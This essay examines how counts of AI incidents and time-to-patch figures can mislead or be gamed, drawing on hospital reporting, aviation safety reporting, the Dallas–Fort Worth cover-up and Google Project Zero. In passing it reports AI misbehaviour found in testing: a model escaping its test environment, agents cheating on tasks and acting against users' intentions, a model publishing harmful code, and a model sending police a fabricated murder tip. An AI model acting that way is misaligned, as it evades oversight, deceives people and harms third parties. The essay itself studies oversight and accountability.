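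The events in Anthropic's July report can also be counted in more than one way. The three incidents involved six runs, because four runs attacked the same organisation. In one incident, 15 real systems downloaded and ran harmful code that the model had published. OpenAI wrote that the AI Security Institute had identified 19 events in the British tests, two with an OpenAI model and 17 with another lab's. Anthropic, apparently the other lab, referred to "the incident" in the singular. Merging related events is often sensible, but a developer free to choose the unit can divide its count by ten without leaving anything out.

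Big developers usually have more incidents than small ones, so a fair comparison has to divide the count by some measure of size. The choice of measure can reverse the ranking, as these invented figures show.

| | Developer C | Developer D |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents | 40 | 12 |
| Models | 10 | 2 |
| Users | 400 million | 40 million |
| Agent-hours | 20 million | 24 million |
| Incidents per model | 4 | 6 |
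| Incidents per 100 million users | 10 | 30 |
| Incidents per million agent-hours | 2 | 0.5 |

Company D looks safer on the raw count and per agent-hour, while Company C looks safer per model and per user, so each could advertise a true number that favors it.

Incidents per model is the weakest of the three rates. It counts a model that millions of people use every day the same as one that hardly anyone uses, and a developer can lower it by giving each minor update its own name.

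A rate per user makes more sense for harm to customers, such as bad medical advice from a chatbot, than for the 2026 incidents. The Hugging Face breach and all four of Anthropic's incidents took place in tests, which have no users. The rate would also fall if a developer signed up millions of people who only ask for recipes, even if its agents behaved as badly as before.

Agent-hours, the total time that agents spend working, come closer to measuring the opportunities for an agent to do something wrong. Each of the seven runs in Anthropic's four incidents involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work, and a rate per run would count each of them the same as a run that finished in a minute. But a tracker that uses agent-hours needs a rule for agents that work in parallel, because hundreds of agents took part in the Hugging Face breach. A faster model also takes more actions in an hour, so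 its hourly rate could go up even if it made fewer mistakes per action.

Whichever denominator a tracker picks, it must include only cases where an incident could have happened. Three incidents in 141,006 runs is about one in 47,000. Four in 481 million transcripts is about one in 120 million, which looks more than 2,000 times better despite the extra incident. The second rate is so low because Anthropic deliberately included a vast number of transcripts in which trouble was unlikely. Anthropic gave these totals to show how widely it had searched, but a marketing department could easily present them as a safety record.

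The opposite problem arises when every case is difficult. Mills notes that Claude Opus 5.5 tried to escape its test environment in 1.5 percent of runs in one set of experiments. That rate is far higher than one in 47,000, but in those experiments the model could not solve the task without escaping. A developer that publishes results from hard tests will look worse than one that runs easy tests, even though it may well know more about its models.

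### Databases that rely on published reports

Public databases avoid some of these problems because developers do not control what goes into them. But an event enters a press-based database only if someone outside the company learns of it, a journalist finds it interesting and the database includes the story. If the press covered 5 percent of 200 harmful events one year, a database would record 10. If it covered 12 percent of 150 the next year, the database would record 18. The recorded count would have risen by 80 percent even though the number of harmful events fell by a quarter.

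Coverage probably increased in the second half of 2026, when the Hugging Face breach made misbehaving agents front-page news. An odd event that no reporter would have covered in May could be a story by September. The wiki episode began in May but became public months later, so a chart of incidents by publication date would place it months too late.

The OECD's monitor, which collects and classifies news automatically, also records some stories in which nothing has gone wrong yet. Its "hazard" category covers events that could plausibly lead to harm. *AI Misalignment Leads to Harmful and Violent Outputs in Language Models* (2026), an entry based on press reports of a research study, has this label. So does *OpenAI CEO Warns of ChatGPT Agent Data Disclosure Risks* (2025), an entry from six months earlier about the chief executive's warning on sharing data with a ChatGPT agent. Readers can filter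 out hazards and count only incidents. A total that combines the two includes research and warnings as well as harm, so it rises when a chief executive speaks frankly about risks.

Human editors can use more judgement, but their criteria can change over time. The AI Incident Database began as a project in 2018, and Sean McGregor, who founded it, says in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* (2026) that it still constantly refines its criteria for accepting incidents. A long-term trend in its totals may therefore partly reflect changes in editorial policy. The database's founders hoped that companies would contribute their own cases, but few have. McGregor blames product liability, which makes companies wary of recording harm. Many companies do keep bug reports and user complaints, which serve some of the same purposes but aren't labelled as records of harm.

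Incident counts drawn from companies' own publications are also biased against companies that disclose more. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. Twenty-one come from Anthropic's system cards, the safety documents it publishes with new models, and three from a single OpenAI blog post. The difference mainly reflects that Anthropic described more cases in enough detail to be included, but a ranking based on the list would make its agents look seven times worse than OpenAI's. METR does not present the list as a ranking, and it warns that companies may have missed or withheld much more severe incidents. Eighteen cases come from METR's own tests, in which it found more than 100 solutions that involved cheating and included only those it considered most interesting.

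### Do reporting rates track safety? Evidence from English hospitals

Hospitals have counted their mistakes for much longer than AI developers have, and on a far larger scale. In *Can Patient Safety Incident Reports Be Used to Compare Hospital Safety?*, Howell, Burns and colleagues (2015) examined 5,879,954 incident reports that England's national reporting system collected from acute hospitals over a decade, to find out whether a hospital's reporting rate could be used as a measure of its safety. They also compared the rates with surveys of hospital staff.

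The patient suffered no harm in 70.3 percent of the reported events, and the people reporting them judged that only 0.9 percent had led to severe harm or death. A hospital with that mix could cut its total by 70 percent by no longer recording harmless events, but this would prevent no injuries and the hospital would lose most of its warnings.

Reporting depended heavily on who was doing it. Doctors reported more incidents that caused harm than near misses, and some specialties reported more near misses than others. Two equally safe hospitals could therefore have different totals if they employed different kinds of staff. In the surveys, people also reported more when their workplace was open and they feared punishment less. A high rate can be a sign of a healthy safety culture, and a manager who punishes staff for high numbers is likely to get lower ones.

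Howell and colleagues concluded that nobody should use reporting rates to assess hospital safety. They did not suggest abandoning the reports, which they thought would be more useful if staff trusted the system and got a response.

American hospitals have had similar trouble with counts drawn from billing records instead of staff reports. Johns Hopkins Medicine (2016) describes a review of 19 studies of these measures. Peter Pronovost, one of the researchers, said the variation in how hospitals coded medical errors "severely limits our ability to count safety events". With billing records, the counts depended on how hospitals classified errors rather than on whether staff reported them.

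The comparison with AI is imperfect because a nurse's mistake may leave no trace unless somebody writes it down, while an AI agent usually leaves a transcript that its developer can search months later, as Anthropic did. Developers can therefore measure their search effort directly, and could publish how many transcripts they searched, and how they searched them, alongside their incident counts.

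## Suppressed reports and the record of aviation

A developer that has found an incident, and knows that it fits the definition, can still keep quiet. Suppose that reporting it costs the developer *L*, in whatever units it uses to add up lawsuits, lost sales and embarrassment. Silence costs nothing if the incident stays secret. If it comes out anyway, which happens with probability *p*, the developer pays *F*, which covers the damage a report would have done and the extra punishment for hiding it. A developer that cares only about its own costs will stay silent when

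L > pF

With *L* = 20, *F* = 100 and *p* = 0.1, the expected loss from silence is 10, which is less than the loss of 20 from reporting. If *p* rises to 0.25, the expected loss from silence rises to 25, and reporting becomes the better choice. Reporting is also better if *p* stays at 0.1 but *L* falls to 5. With the original *L* and *p*, raising *F* above 200 would have the same effect, but Illinois's top fine of $1 million for a first failure to report adds little to *F* for a company with billions in revenue.

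*p* depends largely on whether employees talk. Suppose that each person who knows about an incident has an independent 2 percent chance of telling an outsider. If 5 people know, *p* is about 0.1. If 15 know, it is about 0.26, which is high enough that the company does better by reporting the incident. Suppose the company's contracts also threaten former staff with the loss of their shares if they criticise it, and this halves each person's chance of speaking. With 15 people, *p* falls to 0.14, and the company again does better by staying silent. Legal protection for whistleblowers raises *p*. Two developers with the same incidents could therefore publish different counts because their staff have different contracts, and the one whose staff can speak more freely would look worse. A company can also lower *p* by telling fewer of its staff about an incident, but then the engineers who could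 fix the flaw may never hear of it.

### What a report costs an AI developer

Legal liability may be the largest part of *L*. McGregor points out that nobody can sue for damages without showing a harm, and an incident record describes one. In March 2026 a jury found Meta and Google liable in a trial over social media addiction, while roughly two thousand similar lawsuits awaited the outcome. McGregor expects courts to increasingly treat AI systems as products that can be defective. In the discovery stage of an American lawsuit, each side must hand over relevant documents, which could include an engineer's honest account of what went wrong.

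The developer therefore takes on some of *L* when it writes the account, even if it never publishes. This is worse for counting incidents than a reluctance to publish, because an auditor who arrives later may find no record.

McGregor advises companies to collect incidents internally and have their lawyers turn them into engineering requirements without increasing liability. That could lead to more repairs. But an auditor might then find a rule that agents must ask before sending email, with no mention of the email that prompted it. The company would have become better at correcting mistakes while leaving less evidence of them.

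Bad press and lost contracts add to *L*, and investors may also punish a company for disclosing an incident. These losses depend partly on what rivals do. A hospital choosing between two AI vendors may drop the one that announced an incident, even if the other had a worse one and said nothing. If both vendors announce their incidents, neither is at much of a disadvantage.

### Reasons not to look

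Arnold and Llerena warned that a company may skip a risk assessment if its legal duties begin only after it has done one. The inequality shows when skipping the assessment benefits a company that has seen only an odd log entry.

Suppose that a company that never investigated can plead ignorance if the incident comes out, and so pays 60 instead of 100. Keep L = 20, and let p = 0.25. A company that knows it has a reportable incident will report it, since reporting costs 20 and hiding it has an expected cost of 0.25 × 100 = 25. A company that has not yet looked will choose not to investigate, since investigating and then having to report would cost 20, while not investigating has an expected cost of only 0.25 × 60 = 15. Penalties that make companies report the incidents they know about can therefore discourage other companies from looking for them.

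The chance that the event is harmless reduces both expected costs by the same proportion, so it doesn't change the choice. A company has less reason to investigate because of the expense, but more reason if it could find and fix a dangerous flaw. The reasonable-belief deadlines in New York and Illinois do not remove the incentive not to investigate, because a company can avoid collecting the facts.

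### The Aviation Safety Reporting System

In October 1974, according to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, United Airlines had an incident that foreshadowed the crash of TWA Flight 514 that December, but the information had stayed inside the company. The US regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), started a voluntary reporting programme in spring 1975. It soon decided that NASA should run the programme, and the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) opened in April 1976.

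FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) and NASA's briefing set out the procedure:

1. **Someone sends a report to NASA.** The reporter can be a pilot, air traffic controller, mechanic, flight attendant or anyone else who has seen a safety problem. The FAA can suspend a pilot's licence and NASA cannot, so pilots have less to fear from telling NASA. NASA also bars the system's analysts from holding ongoing jobs with the FAA or airlines.
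2. **NASA separates out accidents and crimes.** It passes these reports to the authorities with the names still attached, so nobody can use the system to hide from an accident investigation.
3. **Two analysts read each report within five working days.** If they find a hazard, they can send an alert without names to an organisation able to fix it. After one alert in 2023, Los Angeles airport agreed to enlarge and move a painted X that was hard to make out in bad weather.
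4. **NASA removes the reporter's identity.** An analyst may telephone the reporter first to clear up details. NASA then returns the strip of the form that carries the name, stamped with the date, and keeps no copy. The strip is the reporter's proof of having filed.
5. **The information goes into a public database.** Analysts code the reports that deserve further study, and NASA destroys the originals, which leaves no named document for anyone to demand later.

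The FAA also gives people an incentive to report. If it learns of a violation from another source, it may still record the violation, but it will waive the fine or suspension for someone who reported it to NASA. The violation must have been unintentional and must not have involved a crime, an accident or a lack of competence, and the person must have had no violation on record for the previous five years. The person must deliver or mail the report to NASA within 10 days of the violation, or of when they knew or should have known about it. Without the deadline, people could wait to see whether the FAA caught them before reporting.

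Confidentiality brings *L* close to zero, and the waiver reduces the penalty for a person who files if the violation is discovered. People therefore have little reason to stay silent, even when *p* is low. Talbot Martin, who advises members of the pilots' association AOPA, tells them to file even if they learn of a possible problem more than 10 days after the event, because a pilot who never files can get no benefit.

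These incentives produce many reports, but nobody can infer an accident rate from their number. The system received about 400 reports a month in its early days and 8,841 a month in 2023, though flying did not become 22 times more dangerous. Reports fell by 39 percent between 2019 and 2020, from 107,879 to 65,656, when the pandemic grounded much of the world's fleet. The number of reports also depends on the available channels. Rosenkrans (2012), in *Voluntary Revelations*, describes a far higher volume of reports from controllers after they got their own voluntary programme, which began sending copies to ASRS in November 2009.

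People also choose which events to report. A pilot who thinks the FAA may have noticed a mistake has more reason to file than one who is sure nobody saw it. The database can show that a hazard exists and how it arises, but not how common it is or which airline has it most. ASRS has no power to correct anything itself, and NASA (2021) states that it is neither a whistleblowing system nor a means of enforcement.

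### How Dallas–Fort Worth kept its error count low

ASRS relies on individuals choosing to report. Air traffic control facilities also had a duty to investigate and report their own controllers' errors, and managers at one facility evaded this duty in two ways.

The radar facility at Dallas–Fort Worth guides aircraft to and from the airports in the area. Its controllers normally had to keep aircraft at least 3 miles apart horizontally or 1,000 feet vertically. If a controller let the distance fall below 90 percent of the minimum, the FAA called it an operational error.

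The Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General's *Alleged Cover-up of Operational Errors at DFW TRACON* (2005) describes the first method. From about 1996, supervisors handled a suspected error by asking the controller whether the aircraft had been too close. If the controller said no, they closed the case. They could replay the radar and voice recordings only if the controller admitted there might have been an error. In October 2000 the manager put this rule in writing, ordering that nobody use the recordings "until an error is declared".

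Anne Whiteman, who worked in air traffic control at the airport, complained to government hotlines in 2002. FAA headquarters confirmed two of the three incidents she described, but treated them as separate lapses and missed the practice behind them. In 2004 she went to the Office of Special Counsel, a federal agency that handles whistleblower disclosures, and her complaint led to the inspector general's investigation. She said that her superiors retaliated against her and that co-workers harassed her.

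The Dallas facility had reported 2 operational errors between 1 January and 24 June 2004. The next day, a newer manager ordered staff to replay the recordings for every suspected error. The facility reported 36 errors in the rest of the year, 28 of them of moderate severity and none of high severity. The increase probably came from the new checks rather than from more dangerous air traffic.

Whiteman largely blamed an incentive scheme that gave controllers four hours off if the facility went 90 days without an error. The investigators disagreed, because the restriction on recordings was years older than the scheme, which granted the time off only once and ended after a one-year trial. One supervisor suggested another motive. He said the former manager had told him that the manager's own performance ratings depended partly on the number of errors.

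The same report contains evidence that underreporting was more widespread. Twenty control centres for long-distance traffic had equipment that detected errors automatically. They handled about a quarter of the country's air traffic operations but reported 684 errors in the 2003 fiscal year. The other 504 facilities, which relied on staff to report their own errors, handled about three-quarters of operations and reported 501. Per operation, the centres reported about four times as many errors. The two kinds of traffic differ, but the investigators did not think the centres could really be making that many more errors.

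After the first investigation, the Dallas managers did investigate suspected errors, but they often misclassified them. The Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General's *Alleged Cover-up of Operational Errors at DFW TRACON* (2008) identifies 62 misclassified events between November 2005 and July 2007. Managers had recorded 39 as pilots' mistakes and 23 as "non-events". In fact, 52 were operational errors, including 15 in the FAA's two most serious categories. In the other ten events, an aircraft had entered another controller's airspace without proper coordination.

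The airport's three radar sensors could give readings up to 300 feet apart for the same event. Managers often picked a sensor that showed enough separation and ignored the one that fed the controller's screen. They also closed cases by saying that controllers and pilots had coordinated before the aircraft came too close, when the recordings showed that they had coordinated afterwards.

The investigators compared Dallas with other radar facilities for March to July 2007. At Dallas, 8 of the 32 events blamed on pilots (25 percent) should have been counted as controllers' errors. At the other facilities, 14 of 533 (about 3 percent) should have been. The gap may be somewhat overstated, because the investigators examined the Dallas recordings more thoroughly and only sampled those from other facilities. But they had other evidence that the managers acted intentionally. Two managers said they saw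 it as their job to find a way, within the rules, to avoid blaming the controller. Regional safety staff had also told the facility that some of the cases were obvious errors.

The investigators could not find a specific motive. Pay seemed unlikely to be the reason, since FAA raises required the whole agency to meet at least 27 of 30 national targets. Only one target concerned operational errors, and a single facility could hardly affect the result. Removing financial rewards from a measure may therefore not be enough to stop people gaming it.

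The FAA made the second episode easier. It had promised two years of unannounced inspections, but the last one took place in June 2005. After that, headquarters staff reviewed some radar data remotely and asked the facility to assess itself. The managers reported "100% compliance", and nobody checked their report. In August 2007, with the new investigation under way, the FAA named Dallas its region's large radar facility of the year, an award based partly on the number of operational errors. FlightGlobal quotes the FAA's later admission that its commitment "was not executed upon appropriately".

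Relabelling also moved the blame to pilots, at least three of whom received letters of warning or correction over the misclassified events. An AI developer could similarly record its own failure as misuse by a customer or a fault in a supplier's test environment. If a count falls suddenly, it is worth checking whether the count in a neighbouring category has risen.

Whistleblowers were essential to both investigations, though they were not always right. In the second, Whiteman and a confidential source pointed to 12 suspected cases, and all 12 had been misclassified. The search that followed found 50 more. A retired controller listed five others, but investigators could confirm that managers had mishandled only one of them. He said he had reported another to a supervisor, but travel receipts showed that the supervisor was out of town that day. Tips like these are a good reason to search a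 developer's records, but a tracker that counted every tip would include some events that never happened.

### What auditors made of the rise in 2010

In July 2008 the FAA began the Air Traffic Safety Action Program (ATSAP), the controllers' programme that later sent copies of its reports to ASRS. Controllers could report their own errors without punishment unless they had been grossly negligent or broken the law. By October 2010 the programme covered every air traffic control facility. Recorded operational errors rose 53 percent, from 1,234 in fiscal year 2009 to 1,887 in fiscal year 2010.

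The FAA said that the 2010 increase in controller errors came mostly from better reporting. Critics could still read the figures as a sign of danger, so reporting errors openly can hurt an organisation even when the explanation is innocent. *Flying*, an aviation magazine, warned in *Controller Errors Increased 51 Percent in 2010* (2011) that its own headline might mislead, and noted that a *Washington Post* story had not mentioned the new reporting policy until its last paragraph.

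The Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General's *FAA's Efforts To Track and Mitigate Air Traffic Losses of Separation* (2013) tested the FAA's explanation. The auditors found that errors had also risen at the long-distance centres, which had used automatic detection for years. They also found that 147 of the new errors were landings in Southern California that had been allowed under a special waiver. A safety office revoked the waiver in 2010 and reclassified the landings. The figures for "other facilities" below are calculated by subtraction from the audit's totals.

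| | 2009 | 2010 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centres with automatic detection | 353 | 489 | 39% |
| Other facilities | 881 | 1,398 | 59% |
| Other facilities without the 147 landings | 881 | 1,251 | 42% |
| All facilities | 1,234 | 1,887 | 53% |

Excluding the reclassified landings, errors rose almost as fast at the centres as elsewhere. If better reporting had caused most of the increase, errors should have risen much faster at the facilities that relied on people to report them.

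Flying did not necessarily become 40 percent more dangerous. The FAA had also become stricter about controllers who failed to correct a pilot's misreading of an instruction, and staff had better tools for replaying incidents. Either change could have raised the count even if controllers made no more mistakes than before. If the whole increase at the centres was real and none of the increase elsewhere was, a rise in errors accounts for 136 of the 653 extra cases, or 21 percent. If errors rose by 39 percent everywhere, that rise accounts for about 73 percent. The auditors concluded only that part of the increase was real. They could not say how much, because the FAA had no reliable baseline for how often aircraft came too close to each other.

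Errors in the FAA's two most serious categories also rose, from 2.44 to 3.32 per million operations, which makes it harder to attribute the whole increase to trivial reports.

An earlier audit had found a weakness in the FAA's explanation. *Long Term Success of ATSAP Will Require Improvements in Oversight* (2012), by the Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General, found that about half of the programme's event reports covered events missing from the official database. Review committees did not verify these reports, because asking questions at a facility could identify the controller. The programme received 5,279 such reports in the 2011 fiscal year, while the official count was 1,895 operational errors. Many of the reports may not have described errors, since they also covered potential problems. But a confidential programme can collect thousands of reports that are never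 included in the published count.

After jumping the previous year, the count appeared to level off at 1,895 in 2011. But it left out 157 take-offs and landings at Charlotte that had passed close to a disabled aircraft. The FAA first classified these as runway incursions, then reclassified them as non-events after senior officials judged that safety had not suffered. With them included, the count would have risen by about 9 percent that year.

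The FAA also adopted a new measure in 2011, the number of high-risk events per 1,000 recorded losses of separation. The goal was 20 or fewer, and the FAA recorded 24.5. This measure rewards facilities for reporting minor events, which may be useful after years of suppressed reports. But if the FAA had recorded another 225 low-risk events for every 1,000 it already had, the rate would have fallen to 20 with no change in the number of high-risk events.

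Better detection then left the FAA with too few people to check the results. The agency was installing software that flagged possible losses of separation at radar facilities, and it estimated that reviewing all the alerts would add 600 to 900 reports a day. The 16 investigators in its three regional offices looked only at cases in which aircraft had kept less than 70 percent of the required distance. AI developers that scan millions of transcripts must also choose which alerts people review, and changing that cut-off can change the count.

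### How far aviation resembles AI

Airlines fly similar aircraft on similar routes many thousands of times a day, so a report about one confusing runway marking can help the next crew that lands there. AI incidents vary much more. McGregor's examples include a camera that mistook the text on a pedestrian's shirt for a number plate and a chatbot that allegedly influenced a teenager towards suicide. Developers would learn little about preventing one from fixing the other. Aviation is a closer comparison for developers that run similar coding agents in similar test environments, since they may well share a flaw.

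Airlines also have fewer technical secrets to protect from one another. An AI transcript can reveal how a developer trains or tests its models, so the details that would help a rival avoid the same failure may also give away something valuable. Removing names also protects AI developers less than it protects pilots. NASA can hide one pilot among 106,087 reports a year, but there are so few frontier developers that an account of a failure may identify the company without naming it.

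A crash is hard to hide. In January 2025, an airliner and an army helicopter collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington and killed all 67 people aboard, as the National Academies' *Aviation Safety in the National Capital Region* (2026) recounts. Everyone knew about it within hours. When an AI agent breaks into another company's computers, it may be months before either company notices. Crashes give aviation a check on its error counts that AI mostly lacks. Even in aviation, the check is weak. Dallas–Fort Worth airport had gone more than ten years without a serious accident while managers at its radar facility were hiding errors.

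Publicity does not guarantee correction either. Skores (2026) reports in *A passenger jet that came too close to Trump’s Marine One helicopter* that aircraft were still getting too close together a year and a half after the Washington collision, despite dozens of safety recommendations.

AI transcripts can stay searchable for months, which gives investigators an advantage over their counterparts in aviation. Controllers' recordings usually lasted only 45 days, which limited how far back the first Dallas investigation could look.

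### Mandatory and blameless reporting

The main argument for mandatory reporting is that a company with something to hide will not report it voluntarily. A legal duty backed by inspections and fines raises *p* and *F* for the companies that most need the pressure. It also gives the public some basis for holding a developer responsible, which matters to people the system has harmed.

But the Dallas managers already had a duty to investigate and report. They formally complied while deciding for themselves what counted. The numbers changed only after outsiders replayed the recordings, so a mandatory count of AI incidents probably needs inspectors who can read a developer's logs instead of relying on its summary.

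McGregor argues for a blameless culture, which treats the first occurrence of a failure as a chance to learn rather than a reason to punish. Staff in English hospitals reported more when they feared punishment less, and the FAA's experience with air traffic controllers suggests the same. ATC Network's *Increased ATSAP reporting marks giant step forward for safety* says that more than 60 percent of the 21,462 eligible staff took part in ATSAP, the FAA's reporting programme, and credits it with fixing more problems than any other programme.

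The 2012 audit shows that protection for people who report errors can go too far. Review committees assigned extra training in only about 1.3 percent of the 8,500 known and unknown events reported in the 2011 fiscal year. In one case, managers wanted more training for a controller involved in a serious loss of separation with a Boeing 737. The committee refused because the controller, who had been qualified in that position for only eight days, had no "performance history". Managers who asked for data about their own facilities sometimes received versions too heavily redacted to use. The auditors warned that people might come to see the programme as an amnesty.

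In *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, Wei and Heim (2025) examined nine industries, including aviation, nuclear power and healthcare. They found that reporting systems rarely pursue both learning and accountability successfully, because the two goals call for opposite designs. An engineer will not willingly report a mistake to an agency that could fine them for it. Wei and Heim suggest that AI may need separate systems, such as a confidential one for learning and another that can lead to audits.

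A confidential system for AI engineers could copy much of ASRS, but the waiver would be harder to reproduce. The FAA can waive its own penalties, but an AI regulator cannot waive an injured customer's lawsuit unless legislators give it that power, and using it would deprive the victim of a legal claim. ASRS does not solve this problem, because it excludes accidents. A similar system for AI would be most useful for near misses and for failures that have not yet hurt anyone.

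A public tracker would also need to treat the two systems differently. A count of mandatory reports can help in assessing a developer if inspectors test how complete the count is. Grading developers on the number of confidential reports would bring back the fear that the system was meant to remove, and give managers a reason to discourage engineers from filing.

Reporting can be nearly complete when people have little to lose by it. Wei and Heim cite an estimate that the FAA's systems capture 91 percent of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft. Pilots have little reason to hide these collisions. Most of the reports come through one central system, but at least ten others contribute.

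## Time to patch and cosmetic fixes

Once a developer has admitted a flaw, outsiders want to know how many days the repair took. The developer often decides when to start counting, when to stop and how to treat flaws that are still open, so it can manipulate this figure even though the figure looks harder to manipulate than an incident count.

### Six dates in one incident

A tracker could use at least six dates for an incident: when the event occurred, when somebody detected it, when the developer told the people affected, when it first acted to prevent a repeat, such as by switching the system off (first mitigation), when it later removed the cause (full repair), and when it told the public. The steps after detection can happen in almost any order, and some never happen.

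Four of the six dates are public for the false tip to the Philadelphia police. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), Anthropic had set a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One page described an unsolved killing and had a tip form. The model wrote that it recalled seeing "someone matching the description" nearby, although the page contained no description of the killer.

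ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026) gives the dates that the police and the company relied on: the model sent the tip on 18 July, and Anthropic found it on 28 September and told the police on 7 October. Anthropic published its account on 9 October.

| Clock | Dates | Days |
|---|---|---|
| Notice to publication | 7 October to 9 October | 2 |
| Detection to notice | 28 September to 7 October | 9 |
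| Detection to publication | 28 September to 9 October | 11 |
| Occurrence to detection | 18 July to 28 September | 72 |
| Occurrence to notice | 18 July to 7 October | 81 |
| Occurrence to publication | 18 July to 9 October | 83 |
| Detection to first mitigation | 28 September to an unpublished date | Unknown |
| Detection to full repair | 28 September to an unknown date | Still running on 9 October |

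Anthropic told the police within nine days of finding the tip, but the police accurately complained of a "two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident". Of the 81 days of delay, 72 passed before Anthropic knew there was anything to report. Measured from detection, the delay would still be nine days if Anthropic had taken a year to find the tip.

Even the date of notice is uncertain. Bot Mutiny points out that Anthropic's report says the company shared its finding on 8 October, "as soon as our technical review was complete", while the police say they heard on the 7th. An extra day hardly matters over an 81-day interval but adds 11 percent to a nine-day one, so short intervals are easier to improve by arguing about definitions.

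Repair dates are even harder to establish. The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) reports, from the police account, that Anthropic shut down the automated testing process and added a validation step for future tests. Neither step has a published date. Anthropic also cut off live internet access for all its internal tests until it could confirm that its monitoring would catch such behaviour. Cutting off access prevents a repeat of this particular mistake, but it doesn't repair the fault. A tracker should record the shutdown as first mitigation and leave the repair open.

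Anthropic is the source of almost every date in the table. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the tip had gone to spam and that the police learned of it only when Anthropic told them. The police then found the tip in the website's records, which confirmed the first date. Without those records, outsiders would have had to take Anthropic's word for the date from which the time to patch is counted.

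Hoefer finds at least three time periods that could be measured in the episode. The tip almost certainly did not count as a critical safety incident. If it had, a report nine days after discovery would have met California's deadline but probably missed the shorter one that New York will apply from January.

### Flaws that never close

Suppose that researchers report ten flaws to a developer. It repairs eight of them in 5 days each, and the other two are still open after 90 days. If the developer averages only its closed cases, as many do by default because an open case has no end date, its time to patch is 5 days. If it counts the open flaws at their current age, the mean is

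(8 × 5 + 2 × 90) / 10 = 22 days

and that is a minimum, since both flaws are still getting older. Using the median does not help here. It is 5 days whether or not the open flaws count.

The closed-case average also makes a developer look slower when it repairs flaws that have been open for a long time. If the developer repairs the last two flaws on day 100, its average rises from 5 days to 24, but if it never repairs them, the average stays at 5.

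A better figure is the share of flaws still open after a fixed period, such as 30 days. In this example it is 20 percent, whether the developer repairs the last two flaws on day 100 or abandons them. Because the figure includes unrepaired flaws, the developer can't improve it by leaving an old one unrepaired.

| What happens to the last two flaws | Mean of closed cases | Mean of all cases | Open after 30 days |
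|---|---|---|---|
| Still open on day 90 | 5 days | At least 22 days | 20% |
| Repaired on day 100 | 24 days | 24 days | 20% |
| Marked "won't fix" on day 6, and counted as closed | 5.2 days | 5.2 days | 0% |

The last row shows that a developer can game the better figure by closing a flaw without repairing it. The developer can decide that the behaviour is intended, that the report duplicates another or that the problem is too minor to fix. A tracker therefore has to count a flaw as open until somebody repairs it, whatever label the developer gives it.

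The denominator should include only flaws that researchers reported at least 30 days ago. If the developer also counts ten reports that arrived yesterday, the two old flaws drop from 20 percent of the total to 10 percent, although nobody has repaired anything.

Leaving out recent reports wastes some information. Medical statisticians face the same problem with patients who are still alive when a trial ends, and they have a standard way to recover the information by working in stages. Suppose a tracker has followed 20 flaws for at least 10 days, and 12 were still open on day 10, or 60 percent. Four of those 12 were reported too recently to have been followed to day 30. Of the other eight, four were still open on day 30, or 50 percent. The estimated share open at day 30 is then 0.6 × 0.5, or 30 percent. The method assumes that the developer will repair the recent flaws at the same pace as the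 older ones, which may be wrong if new reports have overwhelmed its staff.

Publishing the share of flaws still open after 7, 30, 90 and 365 days keeps some pressure on a developer to repair those that missed the first cut-off. This takes almost no extra work, since all four figures can be calculated from the same dates.

None of these figures distinguishes dangerous flaws from trivial ones. If a developer takes 60 days to repair each of ten serious flaws and one day to repair each of 30 typing errors in warning messages, its mean repair time is under 16 days. Only 25 percent of the flaws are still open at 30 days, but these include every serious one. Reporting separate figures for each level of severity solves this problem, provided that the developer can't lower the severity rating of a flaw it is slow to repair.

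### Project Zero's public clock

Software companies have had to repair flaws under outside scrutiny for much longer than AI developers have. Much of the best public data on these repairs comes from Project Zero, a Google team that looks for unknown security flaws in widely used software, including Google's own. Vendors have 90 days to get a fix to users. If they do, Project Zero publishes the details of the flaw 30 days after the fix. Otherwise, it publishes them when the 90 days are up (Google Project Zero, 2019).

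Under that rule, the public might not learn of a flaw for up to three months, or longer where a fix came just before the deadline. Willis (2025) describes a trial that the team began in July 2025 to give earlier notice. Within about a week of reporting a flaw, Project Zero now announces which vendor received the report, which product the flaw affects, and the dates of the report and the deadline. It gives no technical details. The same policy applies to Big Sleep, Google's AI system that searches for flaws.

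Willis mainly wanted to speed up repairs that pass through several companies. A chip maker may write a fix that a phone maker then takes months to include in an update, and an early notice prompts the phone maker to start asking. The notice also helps measurement because it sets a public start date before the vendor knows how long the repair will take. The vendor can't later move the start to the day it "confirmed" the flaw, and it can't leave a slow case out of its average without somebody noticing.

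It also makes silent patches less useful. A silent patch is an update that fixes a security flaw without the vendor saying so. Vendors may have good reason to stay silent, since an announcement can alert attackers before users have updated. But if a vendor announces its fastest repairs and not its slowest, its published average will look too fast. Users who don't know about a danger also have less reason to install the update. AI developers can patch even more quietly, because many models run on the developer's own computers. The developer can change a model overnight, and an outside researcher may see only that yesterday's example no longer works.

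The notice might help attackers, but Willis thinks it contains nothing that would materially help them find the flaw. This is a little less convincing when the notice names a small component, as many do, because an attacker with an AI system can search one thoroughly. The notice might also bring unwelcome attention to vendors who have no other companies waiting for their fix. Willis accepts this because such vendors receive only a minority of the team's reports.

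On 3 November 2026, Google Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency* publicly listed 107 flaws from that year's reports: 57 closed, 44 open but within their 90 days, and 6 overdue. The closed ones had taken 48 days on average. Flaws reported after 5 August had not yet reached 90 days, so the share still open at 90 days has to be calculated from the other 46. Six of those were still open, and vendors had taken 94, 95 and 101 days to close three others, so 9 of the 46, about 20 percent, had been open at 90 days.

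Averaging makes the record on the same 46 flaws look better. The 40 closed flaws took an average of about 51 days to close. Counting the six overdue flaws at their age on 3 November raises the mean to at least 68 days. Five of those six were in Google's own Android or Pixel products, so the team does publish figures that reflect badly on its employer.

An average time to patch that counts only closed cases is more misleading when the reports are recent. Project Zero reported 14 flaws to Apple on 25 August. By 3 November, Apple had closed four of them, in an average of 41 days, and the other ten had been open for 70 days. Apple had missed no deadline, but an average of its closed cases would have covered only the fastest four.

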